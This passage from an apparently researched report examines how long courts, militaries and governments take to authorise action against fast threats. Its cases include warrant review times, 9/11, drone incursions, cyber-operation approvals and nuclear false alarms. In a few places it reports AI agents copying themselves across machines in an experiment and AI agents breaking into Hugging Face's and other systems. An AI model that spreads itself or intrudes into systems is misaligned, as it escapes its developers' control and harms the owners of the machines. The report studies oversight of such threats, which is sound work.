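The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed at least half of the approved applications or left parts unread. De Figueiredo called the reading "perfunctory" in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*. The average adult reads about 238 words a minute, and many of the approved applications were too long for even a very fast reader to have finished in the time recorded. The correlation between an application's length and the time spent on it was 0.069, close to zero. The results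 changed little when the researchers excluded drunk-driving cases, standard wording and resubmissions. When they read a random sample closely, they found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague or rested on uncorroborated evidence.

The researchers admit that nobody knows how long a review ought to take. A high approval rate may also mean that officers mostly apply when they have good grounds. Judges spent more than twice as long on the applications they denied as on those they approved, which suggests that they weren't signing everything unread.

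Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, that the researchers had chosen not to correct them, and that by its own figures, judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant on average. The statement did not identify the errors. The judiciary's 12 minutes seems to be a mean, while the study's three minutes is a median, so the two figures are closer than they look. A few very long reviews raise a mean a great deal. The study's own mean was 22 minutes 45 seconds with every case included, and 9 minutes 3 seconds after the researchers dropped 17 reviews that had apparently lasted more than 60 hours.

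The recorded review times may be too short, because some judges had reported that the software kicked them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but conceded that their data would probably not show it.

If a worm spread as fast as Code Red, the number of infected machines would grow by about 44 per cent during a twelve-minute review, compared with just under 10 per cent during the shorter one.

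For the proposal that AI systems should report threats and leave force to people, the quality of the review matters more than its speed. A judge who approves an application in 57 seconds adds almost no delay but may also add very little protection. The study opens with Breonna Taylor, whom police in Louisville shot dead in her home in 2020 during a raid that a judge had approved. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, and investigators later found that police had lied to get the one for Taylor's home. A more careful reading might have caught the thin evidence, but a judge cannot tell from the application alone that a sworn statement is false. A judge also could not tell from an AI system's report alone that it had confidently named the wrong server as the source of an attack. Someone else would have to check the evidence, which would take more than three minutes.

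Volume is also a problem. An AI system could easily produce a thousand separate warrant applications in an afternoon. At the median speed, they would occupy one judge for 50 hours, and most Utah districts have one judge on call at a time. A single warrant for a whole class of infected machines, as in the PlugX case, avoids the queue and gives the judge time to read the application properly.

### When there is no time for a warrant

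American law has several ways to cope when a judge would take too long, and the simplest is to reach the judge faster. Federal rules let an agent swear to an application by telephone and send the papers electronically, as the FBI did for the ninth PlugX warrant. By 2018 more than 40 states used some form of electronic system. These systems mostly save travel and waiting, because the review itself was already short. A 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues observed 84 paper applications and found a median review time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

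Police also don't need a warrant in exigent circumstances, meaning an emergency in which waiting would risk someone's life, a suspect's escape or the destruction of evidence. Officers judge the emergency for themselves, and a court reviews their judgement only if someone challenges it later. In 2007 Utah's supreme court accepted a search without a warrant because alcohol would have disappeared from a driver's blood before the police could get one. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that there would probably have been no emergency if applying in person had been less laborious. The case led Utah to launch its electronic warrant system the following year.

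As warrants get faster, the emergency exception covers fewer cases. If police have a day to respond to a threat and can get a judge's answer in ten minutes, they have little justification for acting without one. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the US Supreme Court declined to treat the loss of alcohol from the blood as an automatic emergency, partly because officers could now reach a judge much more quickly.

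A federal court has applied the exception to hacking at least once. In November 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded the passwords they typed, and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. The agents copied the files without a warrant but got one before reading them. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), the judge ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, did not protect the Russian computers. The judge added that even if it had, the agents could not have waited for a warrant, because an accomplice might have deleted the evidence. Disabling a server is more forceful than copying files and harder to defend as a way of preserving evidence, so the police would have to argue that lives were at risk.

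Later review also protects defendants better than bystanders. If the police had no good reason to skip the warrant, a court can exclude evidence from a defendant's trial. A bystander whose server the police disabled by mistake, and who never faces a trial, would have to sue.

In an emergency, federal law lets surveillance begin before a court reviews it, but sets a deadline for applying to the court. Under the wiretap law, a senior official can authorise agents to start listening at once if there is immediate danger of death or serious injury, or in certain cases involving national security or organised crime. The government must then apply to a judge within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the agents must stop listening and the recordings count as illegally obtained. For surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, the Attorney General can give the emergency approval and has seven days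 to apply to a special court.

This arrangement keeps a person responsible from the start and guarantees that a judge looks at every case, even when nobody complains. It suits actions that a judge can largely undo. A judge can end a wiretap and suppress the recordings, and could order a provider to restore traffic that officials had blocked two days earlier. Approval after 48 hours is worth much less if officials have already wiped a server. Rule 41 contains no such procedure for remote clean-ups, so agents who could not wait for a warrant would have to rely on exigent circumstances.

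### Evidence in another country

All of this assumes that the judge has authority over the computer. Russia did not accept that an American emergency justified copying files from Russian computers, and its security service later opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents.

The regular way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance. An investigator sends a request to a central office in their own country, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. The foreign office checks the request and usually passes it to a local prosecutor or court, which orders the company holding the data to produce it. The data then returns by the same route. In 2018 the European Commission put the average time for this process at ten months. The decisions may take little of that time, since each office has its own queue and can send a faulty request back for correction.

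More than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for electronic evidence held in another country, according to a report by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust described in The Brussels Times' *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility of global evidence* (2026). The agencies also found that countries have no common rules on how quickly companies must answer these requests or how long they must keep the data.

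The EU has tried to fix this among its own members. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026) reports that the regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. An authority in one country can now send a European Production Order straight to a service provider's representative in another. The provider generally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. In ComplexDiscovery's example, a prosecutor in Warsaw can order subscriber data from a hosting company's representative in Dublin, and no Irish authority reviews the demand first. A company that does not comply risks a penalty of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

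A judicial authority still has to issue or approve each order, as Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains, and the rules are stricter for the contents of messages than for a subscriber's name. The eight-hour limit covers only the provider's answer, so getting approval takes additional time. As with emergency wiretaps, the regulation lets some authorities in an emergency demand data that identifies a user before a judge or prosecutor has approved the order, but they must seek approval within 48 hours and delete the data if they don't get it.

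The regulation defines an emergency as an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including one caused by damage to critical infrastructure. Ransomware in a hospital would probably qualify, but the theft of a company's source code, as at Hugging Face, probably would not, and investigators would then have to allow the provider ten days to respond. In the meantime, they can prevent the evidence from being deleted by issuing a European Preservation Order, which a provider must obey immediately and which requires it to keep the data for at least 60 days, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

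Even eight hours is long for an automated intruder. The AI agent in Palisade's experiment took 54 minutes on average to copy itself to each new machine, so at that pace it could have copied itself to about nine more machines before the first machine's provider had to answer. Of the four countries the agent passed through, only Finland applies the regulation. American companies hold much of the data that European police want, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the EU and the United States have not yet agreed on what a company should do when their laws conflict.

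When the new system started, the network for sending orders was not ready, so authorities had to use other channels. Most member states had also not completed the national laws that go with the regulation. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries on the first day.

The orders also only let investigators obtain or preserve information, such as who rents a server. Turning the server off still requires the provider's cooperation or a separate order from a court with authority over the machine.

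### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Officials can't decide how to respond to an attack until they hear of it, and the law also sets deadlines for reporting. The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced AI models.

| Law | What the organisation must send | Deadline |
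|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | early warning of a significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| NIS2 | fuller notification, with a first assessment | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| NIS2 | final report | one month after the fuller notification |
| SB 53 | report of a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
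| SB 53 | report of any other critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |

NIS2 also sets authorities a target of replying to an early warning within 24 hours where possible. An organisation that reports at its deadline and gets a reply 24 hours later would therefore receive official advice two days after noticing the attack. Under SB 53, ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent ones go to any suitable authority, such as the police.

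All the early deadlines start when someone at the organisation learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection can take. Anthropic discovered its model's April intrusion about three months later, and would have had no duty to report it before then. The definitions also leave gaps. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody at Hugging Face, so their break-in probably fell outside that clause, though another clause covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely.

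If both laws had covered Hugging Face when it detected the agents, apparently on 13 July, an early warning under NIS2 would have been due on 14 July. By then the agents had gone from Hugging Face's servers but were still running at OpenAI. A warning that day could have helped investigators start looking for the source several days before OpenAI's own alert. A 15-day report would have been due on 28 July, a week after OpenAI had told the public.

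These limits are maximums, and a victim can call the police within minutes. But if an organisation waits until the deadline, the difference between the two laws is large even with a slow threat. A worm that doubled every 1.6 days, roughly the pace of the one Guan and colleagues tested, would grow by about half in 24 hours. In 15 days it would grow more than 600-fold if it could find enough vulnerable machines.

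## Permission to act against hijacked aircraft, drones and hackers

Militaries usually get permission to use force from their chain of command rather than from a judge. The members of that chain are on duty around the clock, so a military ought to be faster than a court.

The best public evidence on this point comes from 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers took over four American airliners. The plot did not involve automation, but the official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, used tapes, logs and radar data to reconstruct almost minute by minute how a command chain behaved when it had too little time.

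### Four hijackings and nine minutes' warning

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, had to work that morning with the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that had the fighters. NORAD's north-eastern sector, which covered all four hijackings, had only four fighters ready to fly, two on Cape Cod and two at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia.

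Under the official procedure, controllers who learned of a hijacking told their supervisors, who passed the news to FAA headquarters. Headquarters asked the Pentagon's command centre for help, the command centre sought approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense, and the order then went through NORAD to the pilots. A fighter would then follow the airliner from five miles behind. The procedure was designed for hijackers who would be easy to find and would want to land.

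| | American 11 | United 175 | American 77 | United 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | 8:14 | 8:47 | 8:54 | 9:28 |
| Controllers suspect a hijacking | 8:25 | 8:53 | about 9:21 | 9:32 |
| Military hears of the flight | 8:38 | 9:03 | 9:34, as missing | 10:07 |
| Crash | 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:37 | 10:03 |
| Longest step before the military knew | reporting, 13 min | reporting, 10 min | detecting, 27 min | reporting, 35 min |

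Controllers in Boston shortened the procedure for American 11 by telephoning the north-eastern sector directly. The sector's commander asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch the Cape Cod fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". The launch order still did not go out until 8:46, eight minutes after Boston's call and at about the time the airliner hit the World Trade Center.

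A faster order would not have saved anyone in the North Tower. The fighters took seven minutes to get off the ground, and they later covered 115 miles to Manhattan in 12 minutes. At that speed, the 153 miles from their base would have taken about 16 minutes, so acting would have been the longest step in the response to American 11. If the sector had ordered the launch as soon as it heard, the fighters would have reached New York at about 9:01, about 14 minutes after the crash. If Boston had called at 8:25, as soon as the controller knew, they would have arrived at about 8:48, still after the crash. An F-15 can fly faster than that, but the pilots would also have had to find an airliner whose hijackers had turned off its transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude.

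United 175 changed its transponder code at 8:47, and nobody noticed for four minutes because the controller handling it was also searching for American 11. A manager at the New York air traffic control center then tried to tell the FAA's regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably the first one, and refused to be disturbed. The center reached the military at 9:03, as United 175 struck the South Tower.

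Detection failed for American 77. The controller in Indianapolis had heard nothing about New York, so when the aircraft vanished from his screen he assumed that it had crashed. For eight minutes the software did not display the radar returns that would have shown it turning back. By the time they reappeared, staff were searching to the west of the airliner, which was flying east. The military learned that it was missing only by chance, when the north-eastern sector telephoned Washington's controllers about something else. A warning about an unidentified aircraft near the White House followed at 9:36, which left one or two minutes to react. The Langley fighters were already in the air, but 150 miles away. NORAD had launched them after a false report that American 11 was still flying, and a misunderstood flight plan had sent them out over the ocean.

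Controllers in Cleveland knew by 9:32 that United 93 had hijackers aboard, and FAA headquarters knew by 9:34. At about 9:36 Cleveland asked the FAA's command centre whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. The command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. When it raised the question with headquarters 13 minutes later, an official there said that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never asked the military for help. The military heard about the hijacking late because the FAA had not decided whether to report it. A call from Cleveland at 9:36 would have given NORAD at least 37 minutes before United 93 could have reached Washington.

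### The shoot-down order

Before 2001, military planners understood that only the president or the Secretary of Defense could order an airliner destroyed. The question of giving such an order for a real aircraft first came up at about the time United 93 crashed. The Secret Service began reporting the flight to the White House shelter at 10:02, relying on a projected course. A minute later, the hijackers crashed the plane in Pennsylvania after passengers attacked them, but officials in the shelter continued to believe it was getting closer.

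| Time | Step | After United 93 crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage the aircraft | 7–12 min |
| 10:14–10:19 | a White House officer tells the Pentagon's command centre, several times | 11–16 min |
| 10:18–10:20 | President George W. Bush confirms the order by telephone | 15–17 min |
| 10:31 | Arnold has the order sent out to NORAD's staff | 28 min |
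| never | the Langley pilots receive it | – |

Cheney's aide Lewis Libby said that the vice president decided to authorise shooting down hijacked aircraft "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing". Cheney and Bush both remembered an earlier call in which the president had approved this, though the 9/11 Commission found no documents to confirm it. The order took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the north-eastern sector, where officers did not pass it to pilots because they did not know how pilots should carry it out. The Langley pilots, by then over Washington, had orders only to identify aircraft.

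If the passengers had not fought back, United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The shootdown order reached the air defense sector 8 to 18 minutes after that. With authority granted in advance, the military would have had 6 to 16 minutes from Cleveland's belated call at 10:07 to find the airliner and intercept it. NORAD officials later insisted that they would have intercepted it, but the Commission was not convinced. The officials said they had learned of the hijacking at 9:16, which was before it happened.

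A faster order would also have had dangers. At about 10:30 people in the shelter heard of another hijacked aircraft, five to ten miles away, and Cheney again told the military to shoot it down, but it was a medical evacuation helicopter. Controllers had also wrongly reported a hijacking aboard Delta 1989, which landed safely in Cleveland. Another group of fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base at the Secret Service's request, and those launched from 10:42 had permission to fire at the lead pilot's discretion. Two groups of armed aircraft were therefore circling the capital under different rules. Bush and Cheney did not know about the fighters from Andrews, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters did either.

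Decisions that would do less harm if wrong were made much faster. At 9:25 the FAA's command centre halted take-offs across the country while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. After the attack on the Pentagon, the command centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and about 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident.

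Later that month, the Pentagon authorised two Air Force generals to order a shoot-down if there was no time to reach the president or the Secretary of Defense. Germany passed a law in 2005 that let its defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2006 because the state would be killing innocent passengers to save other people. Faster authorisation would therefore not make such a shoot-down legal in Germany.

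### Drones over Langley, December 2023

Twenty-two years later, Langley's commanders had plenty of time to ask for permission, because drones appeared over the base on 17 nights in December 2023. In CBS News' *How the U.S. is confronting the threat posed by drones*, retired general Mark Kelly described 20 to 30 sightings each evening, beginning 30 to 45 minutes after sunset. On 14 December, a man across the river filmed objects coming and going for nearly an hour and a half. NORAD's radars, built to find high-flying bombers and missiles, could not detect drones that people on the ground could see with the naked eye.

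The Air Force moved some of its F-22 fighters to another base to protect them. Officials met at the White House to discuss how to bring the drones down. The drone flights then stopped. Nobody has publicly identified the operators. A senior official in the Biden White House thought they were probably hobbyists. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD at the time, doubted this because of the drones' number and size.

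It was unclear who was allowed to act against the drones. NORAD's commander told reporters that NORAD could deal with small drones only if they amounted to an attack of national consequence, and that its sister command for the defence of North America had no authority over them (The War Zone, *Here's What NORAD's Commander Just Told Us*). Outside the base, the Coast Guard, the FAA, the FBI and the local police all had some jurisdiction. A Pentagon spokeswoman told WHRO (2024) that the base commander could have shot down drones judged to be a threat, but that these had shown no hostile intent.

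In a transcript from Rep. Robert Wittman's office (2025), the Virginia congressman tells a subcommittee that this authority was less useful than it sounded. He says the commander asked superiors whether they would back a decision to shoot, and they replied only that the authority existed. That left the commander, who was 18 months from retirement, to take the blame for any mistake. Wittman was retelling the commander's experience and said the incursions lasted over 45 days, so the details may not be exact. But his account explains how a commander who already has legal authority can still spend weeks asking for permission.

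The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on the use of counter-drone equipment in the United States, some of which contradicted one another. Every base may defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent. To do more, such as jamming a drone that is only watching, a base needs "covered" status under section 130i, a law that lists nine kinds of qualifying mission, including nuclear deterrence and missile defence. The Pentagon and the individual services kept different lists of covered bases. According to remarks published by Air University, roughly half of bases are covered.

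A covered base then had to apply for approval to operate its equipment. Under a 2020 policy, it first had to buy and test the equipment and consult the aviation and radio regulators. Many bases had no approval when the inspectors looked. Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, which trains three-quarters of the world's F-35 pilots, was not even covered.

Even with clear authority, the military might not have brought down a single drone at Langley. Lopez writes in *DOD Better Now at Defending Domestically Against Unmanned Systems* that the Pentagon had little ability to detect, track or defeat drones in 2023. VanHerck told CBS News that the military first has to find the object and make sure it isn't a civilian aircraft, and then has to consider the people underneath. But the law contributed to the lack of equipment, because commanders who had to buy it before learning whether they could use it had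 a good reason not to.

### Airports closed by drones that nobody could confirm

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours after people reported two or three large drones. Officials decided against shooting at them because the airport was full of passengers, with aircraft and fuel nearby (Associated Press, *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport*, 2025). Police said at the time that a skilled operator seemed to be showing off. Aalborg's airport closed two days later, and the following weekend Denmark banned all civilian drone flights for five days while European leaders met in Copenhagen (Silk, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*, 2025). Munich's airport closed twice in early October, and Brussels' closed in November.

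Closing an airport is a form of self-protection that the people in charge can carry out in minutes. But it is expensive, and anyone with a drone, or perhaps only a light that looks like one, can force them to close it again. The ban made detection easier at little expense, since police could treat any drone they saw that week as suspicious.

Detection was by far the longest step. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* that nine months later, the police could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at the airport. Eight of the country's twelve police districts had finished investigating sightings from the same month, and none of the eight could establish that an illegal drone had been there, B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reported. Drones may still have been present, but a rule allowing police to fire within seconds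 of a report would have let them shoot over a crowded airport at something they still can't identify.

### New powers to bring drones down

Several governments responded by expanding the power to shoot down drones. Lithuania's parliament voted in September 2025 to let the army bring down any drone that violated the country's airspace. In October the German cabinet approved a bill to give the federal police similar powers against dangerous drones. The best-documented changes are American and concern military bases and local police.

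Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance for bases on 8 December 2025, two years after the flights over Langley. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases* (2026) reports that the guidance enlarged the area around a base that a commander may defend and let senior leaders in each service grant covered status. It also declared unauthorised drone surveillance of a base to be a threat. This change would have mattered most at Langley, where the commander could not tell whether surveillance counted as hostile. A Pentagon spokesman said that some of the information in the inspector general's report was already 18 months old when the report came out in January. The inspectors still wanted a single policy to replace the 20 or so documents.

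Local police needed an act of Congress to act against drones, because an officer who jammed a drone, took over its controls or shot it down risked breaking federal laws on wiretapping, computer hacking and the destruction of aircraft. Since 2018, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had been exempt from these laws when they protected certain sites. The SAFER SKIES Act, passed in December 2025, extended similar powers to state and local police and to prisons. It also let the two federal departments act elsewhere when necessary to protect the public or enforce the law.

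The detailed rule took effect on 1 July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) sets out what it demands and when:

| Stage | What the rule requires of local police |
|---|---|
| Months or weeks before | a two-week residential course for each officer who will disable drones, and a written policy for the agency |
| Before an operation | a plan signed by a senior official, advance notice to the FBI's training centre, and equipment from an approved list |
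| When a drone appears | the officer judges whether the threat is credible and keeps the response proportionate |
| Within 5 minutes of switching on the equipment | notice to the FAA |
| Within 48 hours of disabling or seizing a drone | a report on the effects, including any unintended ones |

No one outside the police has to approve the action while the drone is in the air. Sites with a constant drone problem, such as prisons, can get a plan that lasts up to 365 days. As with the PlugX warrants, officials make the slower decisions beforehand, and the officer at the scene only has to decide whether the drone fits the plan. But the police approve these plans themselves, without review by a judge.

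Training now limits the response more than permission does. By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police forces. The football World Cup was the first large test. Federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American venues by 20 June, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). The trade publication Circuit Magazine reported that more than 700 drones had been seized around match sites by the end of the tournament. That total combines all agencies, so it isn't clear how many drones, if any, local police seized under the new law.

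### Who approves an American cyber operation

Disabling a foreign hacker's server does not endanger people on the ground, as shooting down a drone can, but the server may belong to an innocent company in a friendly country. Spies from the military's own country may also be secretly monitoring it. For these reasons, the United States long required many agencies to agree before its military acted.

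Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, including deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy. Other departments reviewed proposals first and could object. Before a 2016 operation against the Islamic State's propaganda network, officials argued over whether to warn the countries, some of them allies, where the group had rented servers.

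In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Its text is secret, but the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authority to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The secretary could then approve an operation within those limits without returning to the White House. Also in August 2018, Congress confirmed that secret military cyber operations count as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the stricter approval rules for covert action. It also authorised the military to disrupt systematic attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

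The change seems to have increased the number of operations. On the day of the November 2018 elections, US Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that spread propaganda on social media. Cyber Command's head later told the Senate that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022 and reportedly left most of the Pentagon's authority in place.

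Nobody outside the government can say how many hours or weeks the change saved, because the approval times are secret under both systems. The number of operations is a poor substitute, since a president who wanted more could have approved more under the old rules. Planners also know the date of election day years in advance.

The 2018 policy may have changed the response to fast attacks less than people assume. Under the 2012 directive, if an attack was under way or imminent and there was no time to get the president's approval, the Secretary of Defense could already act to reduce the threat, within procedures the president had approved beforehand. The old system was slow mainly for operations planned in advance. Against an unfamiliar worm or AI agent, the military would still have to find the right server and get into it, and neither document shortens that work.

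### Japan's independent committee

Japan has put much more of its system into public law. Parliament passed the Active Cyber Defence legislation in May 2025. It lets specially designated police officers access and disable a server that attackers are using, including one abroad, if serious harm to people or property is likely unless the officers act at once. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to do the same when a foreign attack on important systems is organised and planned, and the police need the military's abilities. The law gave the government 18 months to bring these powers into force.

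Officers normally need prior approval from a new independent five-member commission, which also supervises the government's collection of communications data. They must also consult the foreign minister before disabling a server abroad, because this could violate another country's sovereignty. The government has said it would rely on the doctrine of necessity, under which international law sometimes excuses an act that is the only way to prevent grave and imminent harm.

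If there is no time to get approval, officers can act first but must promptly notify the commission, which then checks what they did and can make recommendations. An outside body should therefore review every case, as with emergency wiretaps in the United States.

The law sets no deadline for the commission's ordinary approvals, and there is no published record of how long they take. The time matters because officers can use the power only when harm is likely without immediate action. If approval takes a day, they will be able to argue that almost every case is too urgent to wait, and the exception for urgent cases will become the usual route.

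The law also lets officers instruct the person who runs the server to remove the attackers' software or shut the machine down. This is gentler and may often be quicker than either of the other options, and that person is much less likely to break something by accident.

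## Missile warning, with minutes to decide and a history of false alarms

On 11 September 2001, the order to shoot down hijacked aircraft took 16 to 21 minutes to travel from the vice president to the air defence sector. A nuclear missile fired from a submarine near the American coast could land in about 15 minutes. The United States has a command system that can get a decision from the president and carry it out in roughly that time. The same system has produced several false alarms, and officers had only minutes to find the mistake.

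### The president's share of thirty minutes

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming strike but before the warheads land. In the United States, only the president can order it. The president may ask for advice but, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not need the military or Congress to agree, and neither can overrule the order.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, usually within about a minute of launch, and radars pick up the missile later, when it rises above their horizon. Officers at NORAD assess whether the warning is genuine. The president then joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and the country's most senior officers, who describe the attack and the possible responses. To order a strike, the president chooses a prepared war plan from a briefcase carried by an aide, then reads out identifying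 codes from a card. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons.

Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to American shores perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes estimates by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command. Blair thought the war room would execute an order in "a minute or so" and the land-based Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes. Submarines would need 15 minutes, and nobody could take the order back.

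| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 min | about 15 min |
| Sending the order and firing Minuteman missiles | about 3 min | about 3 min |
| Left for detecting, reporting and deciding | about 27 min | about 12 min |
| Left for detecting and reporting if the president takes 10 min | about 17 min | about 2 min |

Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Others give lower figures, including the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote in 2016 of a four-minute window. These are all outsiders' estimates, since the exact procedures are secret. If the missile came from a submarine, a president who used the full ten minutes would leave two for everything else, hardly enough to detect the launch and set up a telephone call.

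Launching before incoming warheads land avoids losing about 400 Minuteman missiles in their silos, and perhaps the means to give any order at all, but it does not stop those warheads. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might survive, so the president could choose to retaliate hours later. The deadline is therefore partly a matter of policy. Some analysts believe that prompt launch was the main American option during the Cold War, and that later reviews added slower and smaller options.

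### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and several other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The warning looked real because its pattern matched a strike designed to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The agreement between the displays was weak evidence of an attack, because they all showed the same error. According to a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, published by the National Security Archive, the false warning had entered NORAD's computers, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

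Test data simulating an attack got into the live warning system. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, according to Kimball (2019), and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations and learned that none had detected a missile. By the Pentagon's account at the time, the alert lasted about six minutes. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

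The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to doubt because the number of missiles on the displays kept changing without any pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Bomber crews still started their engines. Officers again checked with the warning sensors, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert. The cause was a failed computer chip costing less than a dollar. NORAD continually sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

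The chip failed again three days later, before engineers had found it. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) described the new information as almost identical to that of 3 June. Officers at the centre had learned from the first false alarm to distrust the display, and this time they dealt with it without convening the conference that assesses a missile threat. The bases had not adapted as quickly, and some bomber crews again started their engines.

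The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (Unredacted, 2012) repeats it from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide how to respond, and asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

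The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball puts it in June 1980. June fits better, because a chip writing twos in place of zeros would produce a number like 2,200, and press reports at the time placed the November alarm in mid-morning. Odom's own notes, declassified decades later, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski described it. The story is therefore weak evidence of how close Carter came to having to decide, though there is no doubt that the alarms happened.

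### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after one of its fighters shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest rating for reliability.

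Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In interviews years later, he said he had decided within about five minutes, though he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. His training had taught him to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles seemed a strange way to begin a nuclear war. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite's images could see no missile, and ground radars had detected nothing, although a real missile would not yet have come into their view. He said he knew he was right only after more than 20 minutes had passed with nothing landing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

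Much of this account relies on Petrov's own memory. He had no power to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, the warning would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Either might have doubted it too, but they would have had less time to judge the same ambiguous evidence.

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computers reported | an all-out Soviet attack | varying numbers of Soviet missiles | five American missiles |
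| Cause | test data in the live system | a failed chip | sunlight on clouds |
| Time before people rejected it | about 6 minutes | minutes | about 5 minutes |
| Main reason for doubt | satellites and radars had detected nothing | displays disagreed, sensors had detected nothing | too few missiles, a new system, no confirmation |

Petrov doubted his alarm mainly because he had learned to expect a massive strike. That reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the American screens showed one. The Americans settled both of their alarms by checking the sensors' data directly, which was a good test because the faults lay in the computers that relayed it. In Petrov's case the sensor itself was at fault, and the radars could have provided an independent check only after he had to report.

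Six minutes of checking fits easily into a 30-minute flight, but it would use half of the 12 minutes that remain in the submarine case, before anybody had spoken to the president.

### Missile defences that fire by themselves

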